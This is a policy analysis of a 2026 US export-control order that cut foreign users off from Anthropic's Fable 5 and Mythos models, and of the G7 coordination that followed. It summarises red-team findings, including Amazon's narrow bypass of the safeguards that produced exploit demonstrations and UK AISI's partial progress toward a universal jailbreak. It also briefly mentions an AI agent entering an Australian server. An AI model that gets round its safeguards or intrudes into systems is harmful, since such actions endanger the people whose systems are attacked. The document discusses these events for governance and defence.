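Distrust had been growing for weeks before the launch. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. News reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. Anthropic says it quickly cut the firm off when asked. But the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

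In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic disputes both how serious the bypass was and how the government handled it. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5. Another source close to the company said, more cautiously, that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected.

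An administration official complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order on voluntary previews. However, Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch, and officials had until August to design the review procedure. Because the procedure did not exist yet, Anthropic could not have completed a review, though it could have delayed the launch.

On 12 June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In a fuller account on 30 June, it said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It said they could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

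Anthropic had set its filters to block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide margin of requests that were probably harmless. Someone who gets one of these probably harmless requests through has bypassed the safeguard but may have gained nothing that an ordinary model wouldn't provide. Anthropic says Amazon's finding was a bypass of this kind. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had shared the report with her and had an obvious interest in a mild reading, but the government could check whether weaker models provide the same help.

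The two sides also give different accounts of the conversations. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic initially told officials that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both could be describing the same calls, in which Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model.

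### What the institutes had found

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers worked with Anthropic to try to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours. No one found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of blocked requests. However, Anthropic disclosed on launch day that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

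Three days before the order, it was public knowledge that British government testers had made partial progress toward a bypass that might be much broader than Amazon's. US officials are not known to have cited this work. It was also already known that safeguards can fail. In December 2025, the UK government had published results from two years of testing by UK AISI, in which every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

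CAISI's role before the order is less clear. It had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but in its June statements the company attributed the pre-launch tests to "the US government" without naming CAISI. When the House committee asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of the department that assesses models. His answer does not establish that CAISI examined Amazon's method before the letter went out, and CAISI would have had about a day to do so.

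Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also stops more innocent coding requests. CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government body's opinion, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, one of the Commerce Department's own bodies thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to act, which is awkward for the department.

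### Whether anyone warned the allies

No public record shows that the US government warned or consulted a partner government or a foreign institute before it sent the letter. The University of Surrey found that users in allied countries lost access without warning, and The Next Web (2026) reported the same of European members of Project Glasswing. These accounts concern users, and US officials could have contacted their counterparts confidentially. But the allies did not act as if they had been prepared. Two days after the order, the European Commission was still assessing its practical consequences, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*.

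The procedure did not make anyone responsible for telling foreign governments about the order. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State Department, which would normally explain such a decision to foreign governments, did not have to approve it.

UK AISI had tested the safeguards itself and had a long partnership with CAISI, yet nothing on record suggests that anyone in Washington asked for its opinion between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. The order then barred UK AISI's foreign testers, along with everyone else's, from the models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign institutes in this way weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared emergency.

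### Who lost what

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and most customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic's older models kept working. This limited the damage, but the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were already using Fable 5 when they lost access. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model could have lost a service they had never chosen to depend on.

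One customer, a start-up called Legion that makes AI for legal work, filed a court case on 23 June because members of its software team in Canada had lost access, SC Media UK reports. Legion argued that the restriction had unlawfully disrupted its business.

The order mainly prolonged an existing disadvantage for European banks, since none had Mythos in mid-June. American financial firms had been among Project Glasswing's first partners, and any that were on the 26 June list could resume checking their software while foreign competitors waited. This is an uncomfortable result for a policy that Bessent had helped to drive partly out of concern for the global financial system, in which banks in different countries depend on one another.

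Security teams lost the most capable tool for finding flaws in their own systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Next Web lists NATO and ENISA among the organisations cut off, though ENISA was still negotiating for access at the time.

Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 immediately after the formal controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to them, but it was still coordinating with the US government about which partners could have it.

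### Reactions in allied capitals

Downing Street asked the White House to exempt Britain and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) also reported that Britain and the EU were lobbying for exemptions and that Washington was unlikely to grant Britain's. If these reports are right, the closest testing partnership in the Network gave Britain no special treatment under the order.

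After the order, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own capable AI. Testing expertise had given Britain early knowledge of the American models but no control over them. Building a British frontier model would address that, but would cost far more than running an institute like UK AISI. RUSI notes that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK had recently announced plans to design one.

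The European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, objected to the US response, saying that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to Newman (2026) in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*. By 1 July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular technology dialogue expected to cover frontier models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes Regnier as saying that European law was "not up for negotiation" in those talks.

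French politicians reacted more sharply. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, called the episode a "wake-up call". Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as another step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services and proposed ways to increase European autonomy.

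It is less clear how the Canadian and Japanese governments responded. The order applied to their citizens too. Governments often complain privately about such measures, so a lack of prominent public statements would not mean that they were content.

Much of the European debate was about owning models. The clearest call for a say in American decisions came from the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to neither the Network nor the G7. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that countries could apply similar standards rather than simply have controls imposed on them.

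### What Anthropic agreed to

In return for the US government lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

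Anthropic also offered the U.S. government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The company hoped the arrangement could become the beginnings of a template for global coordination, but it did not make the same commitments to allied institutes.

Kessler told the House committee that, after the settlement, other developers know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary preview.

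Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It is not known whether the June settlement was a factor. UK AISI did receive Mythos 5.2 before its launch.

### Which step failed

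The tests worked reasonably well. Nobody is known to have found Amazon's method before the launch, but testers cannot find every bypass, and Anthropic had said openly that some would remain. With a longer test, UK AISI might have learned how serious its own partial bypass was.

The bigger failure was that the government and Anthropic had no common way to decide whether the finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing a product. They agreed that Fable 5's safeguards had let something through. CAISI could have helped them judge how serious it was, but its only known assessment of the safeguards from this episode became public after the order.

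Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low for what it adds to existing tools. It might score high for how easily others could find it if a Chinese-linked group really had used it. The two sides could still have disagreed using this scale, but they would have known which facts to check. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models, so governments would probably want to do some of the scoring themselves.

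Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found, and then told the government. The government gave Anthropic no written details, and the company had to work out for itself which report had led to the order. CAISI and UK AISI are not publicly known to have discussed Amazon's method, although the British testers might have been able to say quickly whether it resembled what they had seen.

Allies received no notice of the order because no agreement required it. Better interpretation might have prevented the order, but it would not have created a duty to notify them. Even if Amazon's method had been as dangerous as officials feared, London and Brussels would have had no assurance of hearing about the decision first.

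### The case for acting alone

The government had serious arguments for acting quickly. Fable 5 was already public, so anyone who learned of the bypass could try it at once. Telling many governments about it would have made a leak more likely, and allies would probably have asked for exemptions or more time, as Britain did afterwards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* accepted that if Fable's safeguards were easy to break, the model could pose risks that would lead a government to intervene if they came from another technology. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

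Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order, because it had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass later defended the government's handling of the case by pointing to how much it had done in just two weeks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

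These are good arguments for not waiting for allies' consent, but weaker ones for not telling allies at all. By Anthropic's account, the letter came more than four hours after the government's first deadline call. In that time, officials could have told the other G7 governments and the Network's members that access was about to end, without describing the bypass. The call came in the early evening in London and Paris, though in the middle of the night in Tokyo. A few hours' warning would have given hospitals and government agencies a chance to move urgent work to another model, and would not have changed the decision.

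Urgency also became a weaker explanation over time. By 26 June, Lutnick was satisfied that more than 100 American organisations could use Mythos 5 safely, while allied security teams still had to wait. The general nature of the bypass had been public for two weeks by then, so secrecy cannot explain why the two groups were treated differently.

The government's silence is harder to defend the more seriously one takes its fears. If officials believed that hostile hackers might already be using the bypass, allied governments needed to know that their hospitals and banks were in danger too.

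## What the G7 adds

On 15 June 2026, three days after the US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, President Trump joined the other six G7 leaders at Evian, France. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, also attended. At the summit, the allies could speak to the people who had restricted the models, rather than the model testers they meet through the Network.

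The G7 has no powers of its own, so it works on AI through a voluntary reporting scheme for developers, documents issued by leaders and ministers, and groups of officials who meet between summits.

### Developers' reports under the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process after hosting the G7 summit in May 2023. By December, ministers had drawn up guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the leaders endorsed both (日本時事新聞, *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論*, 2026).

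The reporting framework followed in February 2025. Developers describe how they follow the code, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes their answers online. The first questionnaire included questions about how a company looks for risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content.

No outside body is known to audit the answers, so the framework relies on developers to answer truthfully. A company that exaggerates could be embarrassed if someone notices, but the framework imposes no penalty.

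Nineteen organisations answered in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. Thirty-one answered the revised version, published on 2 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). Seven Japanese companies took part each time, so the number of other organisations doubled from 12 to 24.

The reports are most useful for comparing companies, since every company answers the same questions. An institute that wants access to a model could learn beforehand what kinds of tests the developer claims to run. But the reports describe a company's general practices. In June, allied governments needed information within hours about one bypass of one model, which even a complete and honest report from Anthropic would not have contained.

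Japan has also built wide support for the process. By August 2026 its Friends Group had 69 countries and the EU as members, seven times as many as the Network. The group is due to meet in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027. It can spread the code of conduct to countries that have no institute, but it is too large to share confidential warnings about an unreleased model.

### What the leaders asked for at Evian

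The leaders adopted nine joint statements at the summit, none of them devoted to frontier AI (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). The clearest requests on frontier models are in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*.

The G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, including in the financial sector. The ministers were to work with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, and to consider the effects on productivity and jobs. The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups.

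The cyber expert group deals with finance, despite its general name. Its members come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors. HM Treasury (2025) published the group's earlier statement on AI, in which the group encouraged authorities to follow developments, work with companies and universities, and address new cybersecurity risks.

The group is well suited to one of the problems that Mythos created, which is that American banks could start checking their software before European ones. If an American bank found a flaw in a widely used payment program, US supervisors could warn their European counterparts through the group without giving them the model. The words "as appropriate" let each member decide whether to share.

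The finance ministers may also have more influence than their brief suggests, because they deal directly with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the few people known to shape American decisions on access. Bessent heard Amazon's warning on 11 June and later helped lead work on the US preview framework.

Elsewhere in the growth statement, the leaders called on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions on energy and other commodities. They did not extend this call to AI models, although one of the leaders had just restricted two models. Kenya and South Korea, which belong to the Network but not the G7, also supported the statement.

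### The session with AI companies

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. The day before, Kirton (2026) wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that it would be only the second formal session with business representatives at a G7 summit. The first was with internet executives in 2011.

France had invited 12 technology leaders, according to The National. Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose models were still offline, met separately with Macron. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that it was in both sides' "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he hoped to coordinate closely with Washington, but added that Europe had to catch up.

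Kirton expected the companies to help the allies' case. Their executives could tell Trump that American cybersecurity depended on contributions from trusted G7 partners, and that one coordinated approach would spare the companies eight different sets of rules. American developers have a commercial reason to want foreign customers, which gives the allies a partner inside the United States. But the companies' interests differ, and Amazon's warning had led to the order.

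The guest list also reflected European unease about American dominance, which ABC News noted in the headline *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). France had invited at least one AI company from every G7 country, including Mistral AI from France and Synthesia from Britain. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reads this as a sign that the other members wanted to depend less on the United States while still cooperating with it.

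Macron said afterwards that the response to the dangers of frontier models "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He said the participants had agreed to build a platform on which a number of democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security risks. None of the nine statements was about this platform, so the main public evidence of the agreement is the account Macron gave as host.

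Ministers were to finish the work at a meeting in September, when several leaders would also meet. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to G7 counterparts about a proposed "technology stability board", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers held their formal follow-up to Evian online on 20 October.

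### The trusted-partner proposal

Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that over dinner, several delegates talked to US officials, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. The partners could be countries or companies. Of the ideas discussed, this one addressed the allies' immediate problem most directly. It is not publicly known which delegation raised it first.

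Supporters presented the scheme as a way to compete with China. Sources told The National that if Americans did not want China to catch up with US and European technology, they should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations. European delegations were expected to avoid Trump's quarrel with Anthropic and lobby to be on the list. This was probably sensible because they had little leverage that week, but it meant asking for an exception to the order rather than challenging how Washington had made it.

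The choice between countries and companies would have mattered a great deal. An exemption for British citizens would not have helped much on 12 June, because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were British. A list of G7 countries would also have divided the EU, since it would have included only three of the 27 members, unless the bloc counted as one partner.

Exempting companies would have been easier to administer. Lutnick used a similar method on 26 June, when he approved named American organisations and their foreign staff. He could have added a French bank or a Japanese power company to that list. But a list of companies might not have included public institutes, and businesses use a model for their own purposes rather than to assess it for a government.

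The leaders were still discussing the scheme when the summit ended, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Bitter reported that Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks. The Commerce Department then lifted its controls on 30 June, so exemptions from the ban were no longer needed.

The G7 is not known to have adopted the proposal, though related ideas resurfaced in reports of a US-led coalition. There is no evidence that the allies' lobbying made the June controls end sooner. The documented reasons they ended are Anthropic's new filter and its promises to the US government.

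A trusted-partner scheme would also have solved only part of the problem. As reported, it would have let some foreigners keep using a model after a restriction, but it would not have required the US government to consult them before imposing one. The government could presumably have removed a partner from the list as quickly as it had restricted the models.

### The promise of "impartial evaluations"

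Bitter also writes that the leaders unanimously agreed at Evian to share data and to have "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. If this applied to frontier models, it would be the summit's most important result for the institutes, because it would come close to a promise by all seven governments, including the American one, to have models tested independently.

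The words do not appear in the growth statement, and Bitter does not name the document they come from. The leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors is the most likely source among the other eight statements on Macron's list. It covers recommendation systems and conversational AI, which would explain the reference to algorithmic systems. In May, the digital ministers also noted French plans for a scientific initiative to evaluate digital services that minors use. The leaders' call on cancer is another possibility, since it promotes data sharing.

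In either statement, the promise would concern children's online safety or medicine and would give an institute no basis for demanding an independent test of an unreleased model. Without the original document, the quotation is weak evidence that the leaders agreed to any such testing.

### From the May declaration to the October statement

The G7 digital ministers wrote about advanced AI twice in 2026, before and after the June order. In their joint declaration of 29 May (G7, 2026), they warned that malicious actors could misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted governments to be "equipped with an understanding of advanced AI" but did not say who should test a model before release or who could use it afterwards.

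The G7 planned one project with the Network, to make AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. It would start discussions with the Network's members, the OECD and others during the French presidency. The Network's joint tests had already shown why comparable frameworks were needed. It is unclear how far the discussions have got.

The G7 ministers met online on 20 October, after the June order and after they had learned of the Medicare breach. France chaired the meeting and issued a statement on the security of frontier models. 日本時事新聞 bases its description of the text on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

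| | Digital ministers, May | Leaders, June | Digital ministers' meeting, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Joint declaration | Joint statement on growth | Chair's statement |
| Main AI risks | Design flaws, cyber weaknesses, misuse | Risks to finance, effects on jobs and productivity | Cybersecurity, misuse, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control |
| Measures before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Discussed |
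| Sharing information | Technical exchange on detecting AI-made content | More sharing through the cyber expert group | A coordinated and convergent approach to risks and incidents |
| Role for the Network | Talks on comparable risk assessments | None | Use of its work |

The ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, explicitly including before they put a model on the market. The Hiroshima code of conduct had already included much the same request in 2023. The statement does not set a minimum testing period or make a launch depend on an institute's findings.

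France also wrote that the members' approaches were converging, which overstates how much they agree. The United States, the EU and Britain all now accept that testing before release is useful, but they differ on whether a government can insist on it. The United States has a voluntary preview with secret criteria, the EU has a published law with fines, and Britain has no power to delay a launch.

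The passage on incidents could matter more. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. To put this into practice, they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon a government must pass on a report and who receives it, none of which the October text apparently settles. If they all used the same definition, a developer could send one report to several governments.

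Participants at the meeting favoured using existing bodies over creating a new institution. The statement calls it useful to draw on the work of national agencies, the Network, the OECD, the Hiroshima reports, and international and European standards organisations, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. Network members could therefore explain test results to ministers, who could discuss how to respond through the G7.

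日本時事新聞 points out that this approach suits Japan, which can bring a framework it already runs instead of competing to design a new one. It also saves time. But the existing bodies don't have the missing powers either, and combining their work will not give any of them the right to see a model.

None of the points in the newspaper's account concerns foreign access to American models, so the ministers seem to have made more progress on how to assess a dangerous model than on what one government owes the others before restricting it.

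### Four channels and a possible fifth

The October statement lists four existing G7 channels through which members could coordinate better.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Officials preparing the digital ministers' work | Testing methods and contact with developers |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies | Software flaws and advice on fixing them |
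| Cyber expert group | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Threats to banks and payment systems |
| Ise-Shima cyber group | Foreign policy officials | Diplomatic disputes and responses to hostile states |

These groups can produce practical work. In a separate 2026 declaration (G7, 2026), the cybersecurity group commends a list of the minimum information that should accompany an AI system's components. Much like the ingredients list on a food packet, it lets users quickly check whether their system contains a component in which researchers have found a flaw.

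A serious problem with a frontier model could involve all four channels at once. Suppose testers discover that a model can break into banking software, and the US government considers restricting foreign access to the model. Bank supervisors would need to know about the threat, cybersecurity agencies would need the technical details, digital ministers would have to talk to the developer, and diplomats may have to deal with the restriction. None of the four channels is a forum for export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June.

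The statement therefore raises the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate between these channels, including when a serious problem develops quickly. The June order would have fitted that description. But France presented the group as one of several possibilities that members had been able to examine, and the members did not decide to create it. On 14 November, 日本時事新聞 still described it as an option.

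To create the group, governments would also have to decide who represents them. Japan would have to choose a ministry, because the four channels fall under different ones. The United States would have a similar problem, since at least three senior officials led the work on its own framework. If the American member did not know about a planned export letter, the allies would not hear about it through the group.

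### Why a chair's statement commits members to less

The May text begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". Every delegation had to accept the wording because it was written in all their names. One published copy has two stray square brackets in its passage on energy. These are probably left over from the drafting, since negotiators use square brackets to mark disputed words.

A chair's statement gives the presidency's account of a meeting. Other governments may comment on a draft, but they do not normally have to endorse every sentence. This lets the chair publish a statement when the members disagree or have too little time to negotiate. France has not publicly explained why it chose this form in October.

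Neither kind of text is legally binding, so the difference is political. If the United States ignored a joint declaration on sharing incident information, Germany could cite words the US government had approved, whereas after the October meeting it can cite only France's description of a need that members discussed. The verbs in the October text are also weaker: ministers "discussed" measures before release and "examined" ways to coordinate.

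The form is not always decisive. The G7 Research Group counted one commitment on AI and one on quantum technology in the chair's summary of the 2025 summit, because the members had agreed on that text. A government can also carry out an idea it never formally promised to adopt. But little in the October wording could be checked later, because it includes no deadline, responsible official or list of information to share.

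The most ambitious ideas therefore ended up in the weakest form. The text that all members signed in May did not mention incidents or measures before release. Members discussed both subjects in October, but only the chair put its name to the resulting text.

### What followed in November

France presented the G7 results to Japan at a bilateral meeting in Tokyo on 5 November. The two governments compared their work on AI security but announced no new agreement or joint project.

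The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. The opening parts of FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) deal with Ukraine and the Middle East. There, the ministers welcomed cybersecurity support for Ukraine, but this is aid against wartime attacks and does not address how allies should handle frontier models.

Also on 9 November, France and Canada signed a separate declaration, the Paris Call, with four other countries and ten companies. The signatories wanted advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported, but set no deadlines.

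Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but the US government did not. The Call's members can therefore receive warnings from two leading developers without waiting for the US government to agree on a text. But the US government can order those developers to cut members off, and it has made them no promise. The G7 includes the US government, and its texts on the subject have so far been more cautious than the Paris Call.

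### A small group with one dominant member

The G7 has eight participants, including the EU, only slightly fewer than the Network's ten. Its advantage is that its participants have the authority to act on what they hear. A tester can explain that a safeguard has failed, but a president or commerce secretary can postpone a restriction, exempt a hospital or tell officials to consult the UK first. At Evian, delegates could take their complaint to Lutnick within days of his letter.

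The G7 also gives Germany and Italy their own seats, which they lack in the Network. Both used those seats in negotiating the cybersecurity group's list of AI components. G7 members already share intelligence and coordinate sanctions, so officials discussing a dangerous model would already know each other.

Kirton offers some evidence that G7 promises affect what governments do. By the G7 Research Group's count, members complied with 74% of the AI and quantum commitments from the 2018 and 2025 summits, and the United States with 76%. For the wider set of digital commitments made in 2025, the average was 91% and the American score 84%. These figures suggest that the United States does not ignore what it signs. But a government can easily comply with a promise to encourage dialogue or share information "as appropriate". No G7 promise to warn allies before an access decision is known to exist,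 so compliance with one is untested.

Some of the countries that would need a warning are missing. Australia and Singapore belong to the Network but were not among the guests at Evian. Kenya and South Korea joined the digital ministers' meeting in October, but only to discuss children's online safety, and the G7 members and the OECD discussed frontier AI without them. Kenya had also been a guest at the May meeting, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), so the problem is more the limited scope of the invitations than a lack of contact.

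Australia's absence from the G7 is particularly awkward after the Medicare breach, in which the agent entered an Australian server. A G7 system for sharing incident reports would not automatically have helped Australia. Members could pass on a warning, but only if they remembered to and had permission to share it.

Inviting more guests is less likely to fix American dominance. The other members want access to American models, so they have reason to avoid offending the US government, which controls that access. Bitter's point about technological independence applies here, because credible European or Japanese alternatives would make a refusal from Washington less damaging. But building them will take longer than arranging a phone call before the next restriction.

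The allies also cannot count on the G7 to keep the same priorities from year to year. According to the G7 Research Group, only eight of the 47 commitments in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI acknowledged any risks. In 2026, France moved security to the top of the digital ministers' list of priorities.

The US presidency of the G7 in 2027 could help if Washington wanted a high-level group, because the allies would then have less reason to doubt that Washington would use the group. But if the members have not settled the matter when the French presidency ends on 31 December, Washington could also let the idea drop by not calling a meeting.

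## Ways to warn and consult allies before a decision

When France raised the option of a high-level G7 group in October, it did not specify what obligations members would have to one another. A government could promise its allies anything from notice after a decision to a veto over it. These promises would burden the deciding government to very different degrees, so separating them into levels first makes proposals easier to compare.

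### Four levels of coordination

| Level | What partners get | What the deciding government must do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | An official message once the decision is in force | Keep a contact list and explain itself promptly | Almost nothing |
| Prior notice | A confidential warning before the decision takes effect | Fix its plan early enough and trust foreign officials with it | Surprise |
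| Consultation | A chance to send evidence and objections while the plan can still change | Share some evidence, wait for replies and consider them | Time and some secrecy |
| Joint decision | A vote or a veto | Obtain partners' consent before acting | Sole control |

Even notice after the decision would have helped a little in June. A short message explaining whom the order covered, why, and for how long would have answered many of the European Commission's questions.

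Prior notice gives hospitals and agencies time to move their work to another model. The main difficulty is that one department can act without consulting the rest of its government. The Commerce Department sent the June letter without review by other departments, so American diplomats may not have known there was anything to tell allies. A promise of prior notice would therefore have to bind the department that signs the letters.

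Consulting allies means asking them while their reply can still change the decision. A government that announces a settled decision three days early has only given notice. Consultation is most useful when a partner knows something relevant, as UK AISI probably did in June after its own partial success against Fable 5's safeguards.

Allies have made joint decisions on exports before. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its partners controlled sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, where one member could veto another's request for an exception. But those sales were to a common adversary, and no government is known to have offered its allies a veto over what it sells to them.

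The same levels apply to release decisions, although the developer usually makes those. After previewing a covered model, US officials could tell partners that a model with unusual hacking abilities will launch in two weeks and that they should update certain software first. The officials would need the developer's permission to share the date. Launches are far more common than cut-offs, so this kind of notice might be more useful over a year than a rule written only for emergencies.

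### Four proposals

| Proposal | Sponsors | Members | Powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Canada | None yet; Canada has approached G7 and G20 countries | Would evaluate models before release; no known power to block them | Under discussion |
| US-led coalition | Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Democracies, with no published list | Would shape rules and standards | Nothing binding |
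| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway and Finland head the signatories | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | None | Published and open to more leaders |
| Paris Call | France | Six countries, ten companies and four non-profit organisations | None; voluntary commitments | Signed on 9 November and open to others |

The Canadian proposal grew out of a comparison with banking. Two days after the June order, Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former central banker, said it showed the danger of depending on a few powerful models and compared the problem to the links between banks in 2008 (The Next Web, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). At the Evian lunch later that week, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum in which countries could set common standards. Carney likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international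 body that monitors risks to the financial system (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*).

By September, Canada was promoting a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. AI minister Evan Solomon raised it with G7 and G20 countries, BNN Bloomberg reported. But when a reporter asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). On 3 December he was still urging governments to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Canada is not known to have published a charter, budget or list of members for the board.

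As described so far, the board would not have prevented the surprise in June, because it would test models before release and the US government cut off foreign users after release. An earlier evaluation might have given everyone a shared view of Fable 5's safeguards, which would have helped when Amazon reported its bypass. But the board would have learned of the export letter only if the United States had also promised to tell it.

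It is also unclear who would belong. In November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he proposed monitoring methods and the sharing of lessons from incidents. Canada's account of his meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). A body that includes China could agree on how to report accidents, but the United States would be very unlikely to use it to share a bypass that it fears Chinese hackers may exploit.

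The United States is the main obstacle. Ahead of the December leaders' summit in Miami, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Without the United States, the board could test only what American developers chose to show it.

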